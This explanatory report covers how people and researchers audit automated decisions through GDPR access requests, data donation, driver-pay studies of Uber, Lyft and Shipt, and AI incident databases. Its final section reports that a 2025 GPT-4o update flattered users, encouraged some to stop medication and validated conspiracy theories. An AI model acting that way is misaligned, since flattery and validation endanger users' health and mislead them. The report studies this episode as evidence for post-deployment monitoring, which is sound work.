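The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right of access (Article 15) and a right of portability (Article 20). Portability requires the company to supply a machine-readable file, which is useful to an auditor, but it covers only data that the person provided. Regulators count recorded activity as provided data. A car renter could use Article 20 to get their booking history but would need Article 15 to get a damage score that the scanner's software calculated.

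| Right | What the person can get | Main limits | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (GDPR, Article 15) | A copy of all their personal data, including scores and inferences, and details of who received it | Other people's privacy and trade secrets | One month; up to three if complex |
| Portability (GDPR, Article 20) | A machine-readable file of data they provided | No inferences; only data processed by consent or under a contract | The same |
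| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | How the system used their data to reach the result | Mainly decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects | The same |
| Access in the UK | Much the same as Article 15 | Only what a reasonable and proportionate search would find | The same |
| Right to know in California | The specific personal information a business has collected | Mostly larger businesses | 45 days; up to 90 |

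In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled a disagreement between companies and customers over how much an explanation had to contain. In the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to learn the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, since few people could understand it, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

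An auditor can test such explanations by comparing them. If two applicants' explanations list the same factors with nearly the same values, but only one applicant got the contract, the explanations must be leaving something out.

A deployer can try to avoid giving an explanation by pointing to an employee who approved the result. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's software had flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard their side, or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the software's decision. A person making an access request should therefore ask who reviewed the case, when, and what the reviewer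 changed.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR's rights after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to make automated decisions, but people can still contest significant decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

In the United States, California's law is the most useful to an auditor because it also covers workers and job applicants. Regulations due to take effect there in January 2027 add a right to information about automated systems that make significant decisions. Minnesota lets people ask for the reason behind some profiling decisions and review the data involved, but not in employment. Texas's privacy law also excludes people acting as workers, which is a serious gap. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey in which nearly a third of Texan platform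 workers reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps. Platforms must tell them how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them. The transparency rules also cover software that only supports a human's decision, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee approve what the software recommends. Workers get written reasons when a platform suspends them, and can take their ratings and reviews elsewhere.

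Two other provisions of the directive would help with an audit that covers many workers. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, which would give auditors a chance to collect records from before the change. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another. This would help the organisers of a collective request, who often have no list of the people they need to reach.

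Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and almost all missed the deadline. As of 1 December, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has put it into national law, so most platform workers still have to rely on the GDPR and whatever their own country already offers. Existing law can still lead to large fines. In August 2026, before the Netherlands had implemented the directive, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

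### Making a collective request

Suppose 200 people in Ireland have rented cars from a company that uses a damage scanner like Hertz's. They want to test whether the scanner reports damage that a person inspecting the car can't find. The group should include renters whom the company never charged, because their files may contain damage reports that staff looked at and dismissed.

Each renter should first sign a mandate under Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people authorise certain non-profits that work on data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. The non-profit could also send the data requests, but the company could then reasonably demand proof that all 200 renters had agreed. It's usually quicker for each renter to send the same letter from their own account and receive the files personally.

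Sending the request from the account also settles most questions about identity. A company may ask for further proof only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing, and it would struggle to justify demanding a passport scan from a customer who has just logged in. If it asks a sensible question, the renter should answer the same day, since an unresolved identity check can delay the whole request.

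The letter could read:

> Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please send me a copy of all the personal data you hold about me. For my rentals between 1 March and 31 August 2026, this includes the scanner's photographs, its damage reports and confidence scores, and any changes your staff made to them, with dates and times. Please explain what each code and column heading means. If software alone decided to charge me, please explain how it used my data. Under Article 20, please also send me, in a machine-readable format, the data I provided.

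Asking for "all" the data stops the company from treating the list as complete, and listing the scanner files makes them harder to overlook. The request for an explanation of the codes also has a legal basis. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies may have to supply whatever a person needs to understand their data. The letter gives no reason for the request because the GDPR doesn't require one.

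The company has a month to reply. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex, but it must tell the renter about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month, so the auditor should allow three months. All 200 renters should write in the same week, and as soon as possible after their rentals, because the company may delete old photographs on a schedule.

When replies arrive, the auditor should record what each person received. If 120 renters get full files, 50 get only their booking details and 30 get no reply, the 120 are no longer a fair sample of the group, because the company may have been quicker to answer people it wasn't arguing with. Renters can check their files against what they already know, such as the dates, the bill and their own videos, and write back to list what is missing. A company can't limit the right of access to what its download tool includes,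 and Hase and colleagues note that a link to a general privacy policy doesn't count as an answer either.

If the company still refuses, the renters can complain to the data protection regulator for free or go to court, but neither is quick. Six Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam in 2020 to get data on how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. They won on appeal in 2023, as did drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. An auditor who can't wait that long should treat a refusal as a result and publish the number of refusals.

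The last step is *data donation*, in which people give their exports or device records to researchers or an organisation for analysis. A tool such as Port runs on the donor's device, extracts the parts of the export that the auditor needs, removes identifying details and shows the donor what remains before sending anything. Port needs a script for each file format, so it works better for a platform's standard download than for 200 letters with photographs and PDFs attached. The letters would need a secure upload page and someone to read them. In either case, the donor should keep the original files.

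### How complete are the exports?

Hase and colleagues collected the experiences of researchers on 12 data donation projects that together covered Facebook, Google, Instagram, Netflix, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. They identified 14 obstacles, such as files that lack content or context, measurements that platforms don't explain, and unannounced changes to the files. Every project had met at least two of these obstacles, and one had met 13. The researchers also requested their own data from six platforms and found, for instance, that people could use X in its phone app but could request their data only through a browser.

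The paper attributes most of these obstacles to platforms breaking the law. It's good evidence that donation projects run into them, but it can't show how often platforms fail to comply, because the list came from a group brainstorming exercise by researchers who mostly worked in Western Europe. Some of the obstacles may be lawful, since the GDPR doesn't require every platform to use the same file format.

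An audit may be impossible if data exports don't go back far enough. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that viewing histories typically covered three months on TikTok but only seven days on Instagram, while YouTube users could choose how long to keep theirs. To follow Instagram users for two months without gaps, an auditor would need a new export from each of them every week. Weekly requests create a legal problem because the GDPR lets companies refuse excessive requests and lists repetition as an example. A download button avoids this problem if the platform lets people use it that often. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the very largest platforms to offer continuous access to users' data, which would suit a panel much better.

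In the same study, 2,318 German social media users were asked for their data in 2024 and offered €5 for the first platform and €3 for each further one. Of these, 297 (12.8%) donated something. Among TikTok users, 5.8% donated their TikTok data. At that rate, an auditor who needs 385 TikTok exports would have to ask about 6,600 TikTok users, and the few who agreed might differ considerably from the rest.

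When the researchers repeated the request about six months later, 68% of the first donors didn't donate again. The overall donation rate rose slightly, to 14.0%, and the researchers suggest that people had come to trust or understand the process. But half of the original participants had dropped out by then, so the rate may have risen only because the more cooperative half stayed. Facebook also changed the structure of its files during the second round, which broke the researchers' script and spoiled an unknown number of donations. A weekly test download by a team member would catch such a change early.

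Donors could delete data before submitting it, and 40 of the 297 did. They mostly removed things that are easy to read at a glance, such as searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted any of their TikTok viewing history, which consists of dates and links. In the first round, donors who deleted Facebook data removed an average of 80% of the entries in the parts they edited, compared with 26% for YouTube. Donors who deleted something were younger than the others, at 31 on average compared with 38.

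So deletion by donors would hardly affect an audit of what TikTok recommends, but it could ruin one that depends on what people searched for. The tool should still let donors delete entries, since some people would otherwise refuse to donate at all, but it should record how many entries each donor removed from each category, without recording what they were. The auditor can then tell a person who never searched for anything from one who deleted 300 searches.

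Missing entries are harder to spot when the company left them out. The best check is to compare an export with an independent record of what happened on the device, as the 2025 TikTok audit did with its own accounts. An auditor could repeat the test with volunteers who film their screens for an hour a day, list the videos they see, and look for them in an export a week later. If all 300 videos on a list turn up, the rule of three suggests that the export omits no more than 1% of the videos the volunteers see. That estimate assumes omissions are independent, but the gaps the TikTok audit found came from using the website, so the volunteers should include people who use the website as well as the app, on different kinds of phone.

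This test works only for things people can see, so it can't verify a fraud score. The auditor can still check whether a company's scores fit its decisions, for example by looking for a driver it suspended whose fraud score was lower than that of a colleague it did not suspend.

### Is it an abuse to ask for evidence?

Under the GDPR, a company can charge a fee for a request for personal data, or refuse it, if the company can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It can't do so just because the person wants evidence for a dispute. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a German dentist had to give a patient the first copy of their records free. The patient wanted the records to bring a malpractice claim, but the court held that the purpose of the request didn't matter.

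People can misuse the right. In *Brillen Rottler*, a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, sent an access request 13 days later, and demanded €1,000 in compensation when the optician refused. The optician argued that he systematically did this to companies. An advocate general, whose advice does not bind the court, concluded in September 2025 that even a first request can be abusive if the company proves abusive intent.

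The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would go further by letting companies refuse or charge for a request from someone who abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, notes that the company would still have to show that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, which has traditionally been very difficult. But an accompanying passage would make this easier by requiring the company to show it only to a "reasonable level". The analysis calls the practical effect speculative.

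Employers have a fair complaint about the present rules. Access requests are free to send, but answering one may require the employer to search years of emails and black out other people's names. A claimant can use the threat of that work to push for a settlement, or to get documents that a judge would have refused to make the employer disclose. The Commission estimates that the Omnibus could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, so it's weak evidence that this change would save much.

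The counterargument is that workers often can't tell whether they have a case until they have seen the data. Turki reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute examined how the proposed rules would have affected four successful cases about the misuse of workplace data. The institute concluded that companies would have had more grounds to resist, and that workers might have needed narrower requests or a lawyer to get the same information. Because the study relied on legal reasoning, it can show which arguments Uber could have made but not whether a judge would have accepted them. It also tested the Commission's original text. By March 2026 a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the planned changes to the rules on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), in which the digital-rights network welcomed the change.

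The workers have the better argument. If the advocate general is right, companies can already refuse people who make requests only to manufacture a compensation claim. The new wording would then matter most for people in genuine disputes, who are the people an audit needs. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Commission's statement that it doesn't intend to weaken protections. If so, the law could name the abuse it targets without restricting requests made to gather evidence.

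The proposal isn't law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In early December the Parliament's negotiations were at a standstill because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. European leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026.

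Organisers should nevertheless prepare for a stricter rule. A campaign page that invites people to "gather evidence against" a company could give the company its best argument for refusing their requests. Checking that a company's data is accurate and lawfully used is itself a data protection purpose, so the campaign page should mention it if the renters also want to check those things.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

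Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives rights to researchers instead of to the people a system acts on. Approved researchers can ask a national regulator to order a very large online platform or search engine to release internal data, if they need it to study certain risks to society. Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions can get data that is already public on the platform. Neither route requires volunteers, so low donation rates aren't a problem, but the platform again supplies all the data. The law doesn't cover car-rental scanners or most employers' software. Applications for internal data opened in October 2025, and that month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

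## Auditing pay algorithms with drivers' data

For years, an Uber driver in the UK could work out what the company kept from each trip, because Uber set fares by time and distance and took a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports, and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. The *take rate*, the share of a fare that the platform keeps, could now differ on every trip, and drivers couldn't see it.

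But Uber still included fares in its responses to access requests. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used these responses to audit Uber's pay. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers and sends access requests on their behalf. Through it, 258 of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024.

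### Matching payments to trips

A typical response contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them data tables. To interpret the columns, the researchers read Uber's guide, compared the entries with weekly earnings reports, and checked their reading with drivers and organisers. They also showed early charts to 15 drivers, who helped them decide what to measure.

One table listed trips, with a column called "original fare", and another listed payments. Uber didn't supply a trip number linking the two, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. If the first table had a £20 trip that ended at 14:32 and the second had a £14 payment at 14:32, the payment was probably for that trip, so the driver received 70% of the fare and Uber kept 30%.

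The older data offered a good test of this method. While the commission was fixed, the charges alongside each trip should have come to exactly 20% or 25% of the fare, and they did. Under dynamic pricing any percentage is possible, so a wrong match is much harder to spot. If a £10 payment were matched to a £30 fare, Uber would appear to have kept two-thirds of the fare. If a £30 payment were matched to a £10 fare, Uber would appear to have paid the driver three times the fare. An auditor should therefore check a sample of matches by hand, starting with the most extreme.

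### A column that changed its meaning

Until February 2022, the "original fare" column showed the price the passenger paid, which the researchers confirmed with individual drivers. That month the column stopped matching passengers' fares, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments table. Uber was changing its payment system at the time, after the UK Supreme Court ruled that its drivers were workers, so these changes may well have an innocent explanation. When dynamic pricing began a year later, the column showed the passenger's fare again, which drivers and passengers confirmed.

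As a result, the study has no take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. Anyone who trusted the column heading would have calculated false rates for that year. Only the drivers, who had made the trips, could establish what the column meant.

Plotting every column month by month for all contributors is a sensible precaution. If the numbers jump for everyone on the same day, the auditor should check whether the database changed before concluding that pay did.

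### Why hourly pay fell

Pay per hour depends on which hours count. Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in to the app waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court agreed. The researchers calculated pay both ways, adjusting for inflation but not deducting costs such as fuel and insurance.

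| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available time, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the drop in hourly pay came from longer waits. The two rows imply that drivers spent roughly 60% of their available time on jobs in the first year (22.20 divided by 37.01) and 53% in the second. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have fallen only to about £21.50, so longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the drop. The longer waits may also have causes other than dynamic pricing. Drivers at the discussion session blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road.

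These averages also cover a changing group of people, so the researchers looked separately at the 114 drivers who had worked throughout both years. Of these, 93 (82%) earned less per hour after the change. The average for the 114 fell by 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than the 14% for all drivers, probably because the figures for the 114 aren't adjusted for inflation. If so, some of the 21 drivers who seemed better off may have had rises that didn't keep up with prices. The group also excludes anyone who had already quit because the pay was too low.

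The paper's weakest finding is that pay became unpredictable. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, but one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, and one trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023. Since models trained on older trips could still predict new pay that well, the −54 probably has more to do with the 2022 data or an unstable model than with drivers' experience becoming useless as a guide to pay.

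### How a stable average can hide losses

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures and that the percentage it kept, averaged across the week, had been stable for several years. The study partly supports Uber, because drivers' mean share of the fare remained at 75% after dynamic pricing. But their median share fell to 71%, and only 46% of drivers kept an average share of 75% or more.

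Five invented trips, each by a different driver, show how all of this can be true. Under the old 25% commission, every driver would have received 75% of the fare.

| Driver | Share of the fare | Pay if every fare is £20 | Fare if fares vary | Pay if fares vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | £12.40 | £50 | £31.00 |
| B | 68% | £13.60 | £30 | £20.40 |
| C | 71% | £14.20 | £20 | £14.20 |
| D | 74% | £14.80 | £15 | £11.10 |
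| E | 100% | £20.00 | £10 | £10.00 |
| All | Mean 75%, median 71% | £75 of £100 | £125 | £86.70 |

If five drivers each complete a £20 fare, together they still receive £75 of the £100, and the company can truthfully say that its average cut hasn't changed. But four of them are paid less than the £15 they would have received before.

The last two columns also account for the study's finding that Uber takes a bigger share of expensive fares. The mean of the five percentages is still 75%, but the drivers now receive only 69% of the total fares. When a company quotes an average take rate, an auditor should ask whether it averaged the percentages or divided the total it kept by the total fares.

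Uber's take rate also depends on how discounts are counted. Uber's weekly figures for drivers deduct passengers' discounts from its cut, while Binns and colleagues used the full fare. Suppose Uber discounts a £20 trip to £16 and pays the driver £14. The researchers would calculate a take rate of 30%, but Uber keeps only £2, or 12.5% of what the passenger paid. They argue that the full fare reflects what Uber thinks the trip is worth. The full fare is a reasonable basis for estimating what drivers would have earned under the old commission, but using it overstates what Uber keeps. It would be best to publish both rates.

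Binns and colleagues also estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour of a driver's work, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing can't explain the whole increase. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and according to the paper, Uber raised its commission from 20% to 25% in 2021, so part of the increase came from that change.

Summaries tend to omit details such as whether a figure is a mean or a median. The University of Oxford's *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that Uber's commission rose from about 25% to 29% but doesn't mention that 29% is a median. Uber could then respond with the mean, and both figures would be correct.

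### FairFare in Colorado

In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) measured Uber's take rate in Colorado without access requests, using a web tool they built with a drivers' union. They had first planned to put a code in each car so passengers could scan it and report their fare, but drivers feared that a complaint could get them deactivated. Instead, drivers logged in to their Uber accounts through Argyle, a payroll-data service, which retrieved their trip histories. The union recruited 45 drivers, whose histories included 76,625 usable rides between 2017 and 2024.

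Argyle gets its data from Uber, so the data is still the deployer's record. To check it, one researcher, who drove for Uber part-time, picked up another as a passenger, and they compared Argyle's figures with what each saw in the app. Between them, they could see both the fare and the pay. They did this for several rides, too few to rule out an occasional error.

FairFare calculates the take rate for a ride as:

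take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

The fee averaged 30% of the price, peaking at about 44% around 2021–22 and falling to about 24% in 2024. It isn't clear how the researchers calculated the average. Dividing the mean fee of $7.44 by the mean price of $24.71 gives 30% if the tip is left in the price. Subtracting the mean tip of $2.82 from the price, as the formula requires, gives 34%. The 30% could still be right, because averaging each ride's percentage can give a different result from dividing the mean fee by the mean price.

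More seriously, the researchers removed every ride with a negative take rate, which can happen when Uber gives the passenger a discount and loses money on the trip. Suppose Uber keeps 30% on nine rides and loses 20% on a tenth. The average take rate is 25%, but dropping the tenth ride raises it to 30%. Loss-making rides are part of how the company prices, so they belong in the average. An auditor with a good reason to leave them out should report how many there were and give the result both ways. Binns and colleagues kept these trips, so FairFare's 30% isn't directly comparable with their figures.

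Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber takes a larger share of airport fares, based on the most common take rate (28.5%, against 27.2% for other rides). But the average take rate was slightly lower for airport rides (29%) than for all rides (30%), so the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

### What drivers thought Uber was taking

Before showing drivers their results, FairFare asked them to guess Uber's average take rate on their own fares. They guessed 55% on average, but the real figure was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

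Taxes and other charges might explain part of the gap, since drivers may count everything that doesn't reach them as Uber's cut. But base pay on the average ride was about 62% of the price before tips, so even counted that way, Uber's cut would be only about 38%.

A better explanation is that drivers mostly hear about fares when something seems wrong. Several Colorado drivers described passengers who got into the car angry about the price. One British driver recalled a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber did take half of some UK fares, so the driver may have accurately remembered an unusual trip.

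If a union had campaigned on the 55% figure, Uber could easily have rebutted it, although the true figure was still well above what drivers considered fair. Calacci and colleagues report that some organisers, when the data didn't support their arguments, looked for ways to produce data that did. This is understandable in a campaign, but it would make an audit's findings unreliable.

### The Shipt Calculator

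An earlier audit had the advantage of a published pay formula. Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its American workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it began replacing this formula with an algorithm that workers couldn't inspect. Organisers asked workers for screenshots of their pay histories and typed the figures into a spreadsheet, which took hours. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe building the Shipt Calculator to automate this work. Workers texted their screenshots to the tool, which extracted the figures and replied with an analysis of their pay.

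The researchers calculated what the old formula would have paid for each order. If the actual pay differed, they assumed Shipt had used the new algorithm. One worker received $14.00 for delivering an order worth $187.55, when the old formula would have paid $19.07.

The software sometimes dropped a digit when reading an amount, turning $16 into $6, and an error like that would look like a large pay cut under the new algorithm. The researchers kept only orders whose base pay and tip added up to the recorded total. They also excluded unusually large orders and workers with fewer than 10 orders. This left 5,271 of the 5,684 orders and 140 of the 201 workers.

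On average, the new algorithm paid $0.57 more per order. (The paper gives the increase as 8%, which seems too high for orders that paid over $13 on average, unless it is an average of each worker's percentage change.) But as with Uber, the average hid losses for a large group. Just over 40% of workers were paid less than they would have been under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same workers tended to lose every week, so their losses didn't even out over time.

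### Did the algorithms cause the losses?

None of the three studies isolates the full effect of a pay algorithm on what people earn. The Shipt audit comes closest, because it compares two pay formulas on the same order. But comparing formulas on completed orders can't show whether the new system also changed which orders people received or how many workers competed for them.

Uber doesn't publish the dates when it changed its pricing in each region, so Calacci and colleagues couldn't make a clean before-and-after comparison for FairFare. They relied partly on a popular drivers' blog to estimate when the new system reached many American cities.

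Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own behaviour could all have changed at the same time. Uber introduced the system in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer, so an auditor could in principle have compared London with cities that didn't have it yet. But Uber never announced the local dates, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London.

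The starting date of the change is in dispute. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates Uber's variable commissions in the UK to 2022. If that's right, the study's "before" year already included part of the change.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of Lyft, bases its causal estimates on more complete records than volunteers could realistically assemble. The data cover every trip that every driver accepted in three neighbouring markets, over matching periods in two successive years, and show when each driver entered the group affected by the policy change.

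The Oxford study is good evidence that these drivers' pay fell after the change and that Uber's cut became much more variable. It doesn't show how much the drivers would have earned without dynamic pricing. Even so, *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, states that the algorithm "directly led to" lower earnings for drivers.

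### What the studies changed

FairFare has the best claim to have influenced a law. The Colorado union supported a transparency bill that failed in 2023. Organisers partly blamed lobbyists, who could cite the platforms' internal data. In June 2024 the governor signed a new version. Since February 2025, platforms have had to show drivers, on a single screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received.

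Organisers told the researchers that FairFare's data had helped them negotiate, especially examples of rides with take rates of 80% or more. This is fairly weak evidence of influence, because it comes from interviews with two organisers, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace any phrase in the law to their data. The law doesn't cap the take rate, but it makes future audits much easier, since a Colorado driver can now record both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay with one screenshot.

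Uber began showing UK drivers a weekly average take rate around the end of 2024, months before the Oxford study came out, so the study can't have caused the change. The study's effect so far has been on campaigns. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, calls it the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange led a collective court claim against Uber in Amsterdam that relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The claimants allege that Uber sets pay and allocates work through unlawful automated decisions. Uber rejects this and says it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour.

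The claimants also base their estimate of the damage on drivers' data. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that they commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, which concluded that dynamic pay had cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour in real terms. The hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford study, but the two don't independently confirm each other if they draw on many of the same drivers' files. They also use different starting dates. For its estimate to be a sound measure of damage, Oxera would have to show what drivers would have earned under the old system with the same number of drivers on the road.

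## Incident databases and pooled reports

Drivers could audit Uber's pay because Uber keeps a row of figures for every trip. Many other people have only a bill, a video or a story, like the renter whom Hertz charged for a dent nobody could see. That story might be added to an *incident database*, a public collection of reports of harm or malfunction involving AI systems. In *pooled reporting*, which researchers call aggregated individual reporting, someone collects many such stories, such as hundreds about the same damage scanner, and tests them for patterns.

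### Catalogues of news events

The best-known incident databases catalogue events that have already become public, mostly through the news. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), at least one third-party report supports each entry, and the database held just over 750 incidents at the time. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached 1828.

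The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a much bigger catalogue that relies on software. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI also writes the monitor's explanations of why an event counts as an incident, meaning harm has happened, or a hazard, meaning harm plausibly could happen. In mid-November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. A third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, covers controversies as well as harms and had more than 850 entries in 2022.

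Incident databases check that a news story meets their criteria for inclusion, but this doesn't establish that the story is true. The AI Incident Database's editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most of their titles. The OECD monitor can be less careful, and its entry on Uber's pay algorithm is overconfident. An auditor should treat an entry as a lead and check the original source.

### Why the counts can't give a rate

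A rate of harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number of people the system acted on. An incident catalogue has neither number, so it cannot be used to calculate that rate.

The AI Incident Database's count depends heavily on where its editors look. From May to July 2026, the database added 148 entries, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. This happened because Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, started reading the local press, and then worked backwards through older stories (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The roundup for the previous three months describes similar searches of Balkan news sources.

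Entries also differ widely in how many people were affected, but each adds one to the total. One of the 148 is about scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money from a couple in Florida. Another is about the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

The catalogues also differ in what they count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025. The OECD monitor had about 17,000 entries in mid-September 2026 and was adding roughly 34 a day that autumn, while the AI Incident Database was adding about two. Both track incidents worldwide, so most of the difference must come from their methods.

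News coverage filters out the kinds of harm that most of the audits described so far were looking for. Only five of the 148 entries fall under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation. Journalists are usually more likely to cover a deepfaked celebrity than a grocery worker who loses 10% of their pay. The AI Incident Database describes its early collection as representative of "public incidents" only, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise analyses shares of media coverage. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could be because AI is doing less harm or because journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as share prices.

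Catalogues can still show that something has happened at least once, if the underlying source is good. They also help auditors word a claim and find other people with the same complaint.

### What public complaint caught in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it.

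Dai, Raji and colleagues write that OpenAI failed to spot the problem before release and noticed it because so many people posted about it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI instead describes the rollback as a response to "our finding" that the update was overly flattering. Both accounts could be true, since a company can read complaints and then confirm them internally. The posts are public and dated, but outsiders can't check when OpenAI made its finding or what prompted it.

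This was among the easiest problems of its kind to catch, because it appeared suddenly, affected nearly everybody, and could be demonstrated by anyone with a funny screenshot. Some users were deliberately trying to provoke ridiculous answers, so their results are good evidence of what the model could do but not of what it did in normal use.

Slower harms did not get the same response. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter worked as a crude count of complaints, whereas Reddit threads read as separate personal stories. They also offer the simpler explanation that undoing an update is much easier than preventing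 delusions, which probably accounts for more of the difference in response.

A harm that affects 1% of users, or only people who write in Welsh, is unlikely to go viral, so someone has to look for it. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Someone following the forum could have seen this growth almost as it happened. But no one could tell from the posts how many people used ChatGPT in these ways, or whether the new model caused the growth.

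### Collecting reports about one system

Dai, Raji and colleagues define pooled reporting as a procedure in which people affected by one named system report their experiences, an administrator adds up the reports over time, and certain results trigger an action the administrator can take. They know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

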